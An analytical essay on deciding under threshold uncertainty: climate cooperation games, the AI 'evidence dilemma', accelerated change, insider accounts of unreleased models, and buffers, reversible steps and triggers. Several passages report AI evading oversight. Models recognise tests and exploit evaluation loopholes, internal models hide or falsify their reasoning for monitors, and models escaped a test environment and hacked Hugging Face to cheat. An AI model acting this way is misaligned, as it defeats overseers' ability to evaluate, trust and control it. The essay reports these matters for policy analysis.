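| Exactly 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
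| 145–155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135–165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100–200 | 9 had no chance of avoiding it, and 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

The average threshold was 150 in every version. Widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 chips to 20 was enough to make cooperation fail, as Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted from the payoffs.

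Cheap chips alone can't take a group past 100, so its members have to buy some expensive ones. When the range is 10 chips wide, each further chip within it cuts the chance of the loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets €1.55 for €1. When the range is 20 chips wide, a chip cuts the risk by only 5 points, and the buyer gets €0.80 for €1. The same chip is worth €8 to the group as a whole, but each player does better by leaving someone else to buy it. In general, full cooperation can hold only if

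width of the range ≤ loss / (price of an expensive chip − payment per chip).

In this game that is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

Earlier experiments found that people cooperate just as well when they don't know how bad the catastrophe would be, as long as they know where the threshold is. Information about the safety margin may therefore be more useful for persuading people to act together than information about the size of the disaster.

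### Would a late warning help?

Real governments meet repeatedly, and they may learn more about a threshold as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports a game with both features, played by 240 people at the University of Western Australia. In groups of six, each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended up below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of the money they had kept.

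| What the group knew about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 in round 6 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 in round 6 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. It probably also made success more likely, but with only ten groups in each version, the rise from 42% to 61% could be due to chance. The vague warning did not help.

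Many groups with the precise warning also risked disaster to save very little money. If each player paid $20, the group would reach $120 and have an even chance of disaster, so each player would take home $11 on average. If each paid $22, the group would be certain to avoid disaster and everyone would keep $18. Only two of the ten groups reached that level. Most aimed for the middle of the range, which was as likely to be below the threshold as above it.

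### From students to states

Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that scientists may have to locate a threshold to within 10–30% before countries will act together. That range probably reflects the stakes set in the games more than how countries would behave. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, raising the loss from €15 to €95 would make full cooperation possible even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Governments may cooperate with much vaguer information if they believe a catastrophe would do far more damage than prevention would cost.

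In other ways, the games are easier than the problems states face. The players knew that a threshold existed, that their money could keep them on the safe side and that everyone would suffer equally if they crossed it. States differ in wealth and vulnerability, and their leaders may leave office before the threshold is reached. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues, 2018) found that waiting works only if players know when they will have to pay and if paying can remove the danger.

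People who depend on a resource may also behave differently from students. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a fishing game with 256 fishers from four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Groups of four shared a stock of 50 fish and could talk to one another. In some versions, a change in the climate could make the stock recover very slowly once it fell below 28 fish. When they faced this danger, the fishers caught less and kept cooperating, even when they knew only that the chance of the change was between 10% and 90%.

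The Colombian result doesn't contradict the German one, because the fishers always knew that the threshold was 28 and were uncertain only about whether it would apply. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier experiments that support this distinction. People cooperate less when they don't know the threshold, but results are mixed on whether knowing the probabilities matters.

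Unlike the players, states can also punish those who don't contribute. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so joining was in a country's interest whatever it believed about the ozone layer. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement when scientists can't locate a threshold precisely enough. Governments must still agree that the danger is serious, but they don't have to agree on how close it is.

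### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Collingridge's problem for AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023. It surveys the evidence and makes no policy recommendations. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may introduce measures that don't work or do harm, and these may become entrenched. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may remain exposed to serious harm.

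Collingridge's dilemma concerns technologies becoming entrenched. The evidence dilemma, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, adds the risk that a bad rule becomes entrenched too. Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct therefore applies to regulation as well as technology. For example, a safety rule could expire after two years unless lawmakers renew it.

Their survey also shows how quickly evidence about AI becomes outdated. It appeared in February 2026 and covered research published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured that figure at more than three hours.

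Collingridge assumed that a technology's harms eventually become apparent. With AI, they may not become apparent in time, because some of the evidence comes from tests that the systems can recognise. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. These tests may become less trustworthy as the systems improve.

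### A century in ten years

The evidence dilemma becomes more severe if AI speeds up technological change in general, as William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect. Their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks readers to imagine that everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 had happened in ten years. In that scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. Arkhipov has less than an hour to calm the captain of B-59.

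Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to accelerate much more than institutions will. If everything sped up equally, including people's thinking, history would just run faster. They compare this uneven speedup to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some delays don't depend on how clever people are. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may have delayed the first Covid vaccine.

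Suppose a danger is 35 years away and the response lag is 20 years, so the time margin is 15 years.

| Speed of change | Time to the threshold | Response lag | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 35 years | 20 years | 15 years |
| Twice as fast, with the same lag | 17.5 years | 20 years | −2.5 years |
| Ten times as fast, with the same lag | 3.5 years | 20 years | −16.5 years |
| Ten times as fast, with a lag one tenth as long | 3.5 years | 2 years | 1.5 years |

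In this example, doubling the speed of technological change is enough to make the time margin negative. Even if institutions sped up as much as technology did, people would have only a year and a half to spare.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such an acceleration because the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast as human thinking does. Once AI can replace human researchers, total research effort would therefore grow much faster. They accept that progress will speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Their argument extrapolates a trend to a point it has not yet reached, and METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration covered only AI development at one company. AI could also shorten the response lag, for instance by monitoring systems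 or drafting rules, but officials would still have to read the drafts and agree on them.

### What insiders can see

People outside the leading AI companies are also handicapped because they mostly judge the technology by the models those companies release. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Nine months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had concluded from public evidence that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

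Companies disclose some information about their unreleased models. Anthropic described a "Model 2" in a risk report in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's employees used the model heavily for programming and generating data, but Anthropic had no plans to release it. Outsiders could learn that Model 2 existed but could not test it. If an ability doubles every four months, a regulator who can examine only eight-month-old models sees a quarter of the current level.

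Even with better evidence, Mills's sources disagree about the most important point. Some think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies have also differed in public. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model over safety concerns, while Anthropic argued that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

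Two dozen unnamed sources can't show what most employees think, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But employees who share the worry may also hide it from colleagues, as Kuran's work suggests. The companies have mixed incentives too, because a reputation for dangerously powerful models may attract investors as well as regulators. Giving outsiders more access would remove some of this uncertainty, but the disagreement among insiders suggests that much of it would remain.

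One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people who monitor them. If so, even insiders may be losing evidence they used to have.

### Early limits or resilience

Some leaders of AI companies now argue for slowing down before anyone knows where the danger begins. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes several of these leaders, though it treats their warnings as scaremongering. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities but insisted that this would not mean an end to training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits that companies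 would exceed only as they became able to understand how their models behave.

The argument for early limits is strongest if the methods for controlling AI stop working at some level of capability and nobody can tell beforehand which level. A company that continues until it sees clear evidence of danger may by then have passed that level. A limit set too low also does harm, for example by delaying medicines for years.

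Companies that agree on common limits also face the same problem as Barrett and Dannenberg's players. Each company gains from going a little further, all share the risk, and nobody knows where the threshold lies. In the game with the widest range, only 18% of players kept their pledges. Competing companies could easily break a voluntary agreement too, unless governments enforce it.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for a different approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). (Kapoor was also one of the writers of the survey by Bengio and colleagues, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to it.) They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to find uses for a new method, learn to trust it and change how they work. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine. They expect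 people to have time to notice problems and fix them.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm from any source. Email providers can block fraudulent messages whether or not AI wrote them, and software companies can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. These measures are useful even if the forecasts about AI are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Bengio and colleagues also include resilience among their responses to AI, because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

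Amodei and Pachocki base their position on how fast capabilities improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor base theirs on how fast people adopt them. Both can be right about different dangers. Job losses and bad medical advice depend on adoption, so a society will usually see them spreading. But a model can do some kinds of damage before anyone adopts it. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. One of the models had not been released, so slow adoption gave no protection. The damage was far from catastrophic, though, and resilience may be enough for incidents of that size.

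A government could adopt many measures from both sides, such as better defences for hospitals and independent testing of new models. The two sides disagree most about open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor value open models because they give defenders and smaller companies access to AI, but they accept that encouraging such models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Wider access may justify an irreversible release if progress is gradual, but if progress is fast, such a release is exactly the sort of decision that Collingridge advised against.

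### Buffers, reversible steps and triggers

People who don't know their safety margin can keep a buffer, take reversible steps, or agree in advance on a trigger for action. These methods require different amounts of knowledge.

| Method | What people need to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer | Which functions to protect, and roughly how large a shock to prepare for | The shock is larger than expected, or people use up the spare capacity |
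| Reversible steps | That a mistake will become visible before it does permanent harm, and that they really can undo the step | The harm appears late, or many small steps add up |
| Trigger | Which measurement gives warning of the danger, how fast it is changing and how long a response takes | The measurement misses the danger, or people move the trigger |

A buffer requires the least knowledge about causes. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and can work on paper for a week is better prepared for an AI-enabled attack, an ordinary computer fault or a fire, and its managers don't have to know which is most likely. But spare capacity costs money every year, and Rasmussen expected people to use it up. A buffer also adds little time when a stress keeps doubling.

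Reversible steps require no estimate of the threshold, but they require fast and reliable feedback. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. This works well for mistakes that customers notice within weeks, but badly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if customers depend on it so much that the company is unwilling to withdraw it.

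A trigger has to go off early enough to leave time for the response. If the stress doubles every d years and the response lag is L years, people have to set the trigger no higher than

trigger level = threshold / 2^(L / d).

If a response takes one year to take effect and the stress doubles every four months, the trigger has to be set at one eighth of the threshold. If the doubling time then falls to two months, that trigger goes off only six months before the threshold, which is six months too late, and it should have been set at one sixty-fourth. People who use a trigger therefore need to know more about the danger than people who use other approaches, and a trigger that was safe when they agreed on it can become unsafe if change speeds up.

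AI companies avoid part of this problem by acting when they can no longer show that a model is safe, without waiting for proof that it is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities, and two weeks later it announced that the model had reached the company's "critical" threshold. It still planned a broad release, but would at first limit the most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

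This kind of trigger needs tests that a dangerous model would fail, but nobody has to locate the real threshold. It also helps to agree on the response before anyone has a finished product to defend. OpenAI defined "critical", judged whether Astra had reached it and decided what to do next. NASA was in a similar position when it relaxed its limit for cracked turbine blades to fit the latest results, and it took an outsider, Feynman, to point out that the safety factor was gone.
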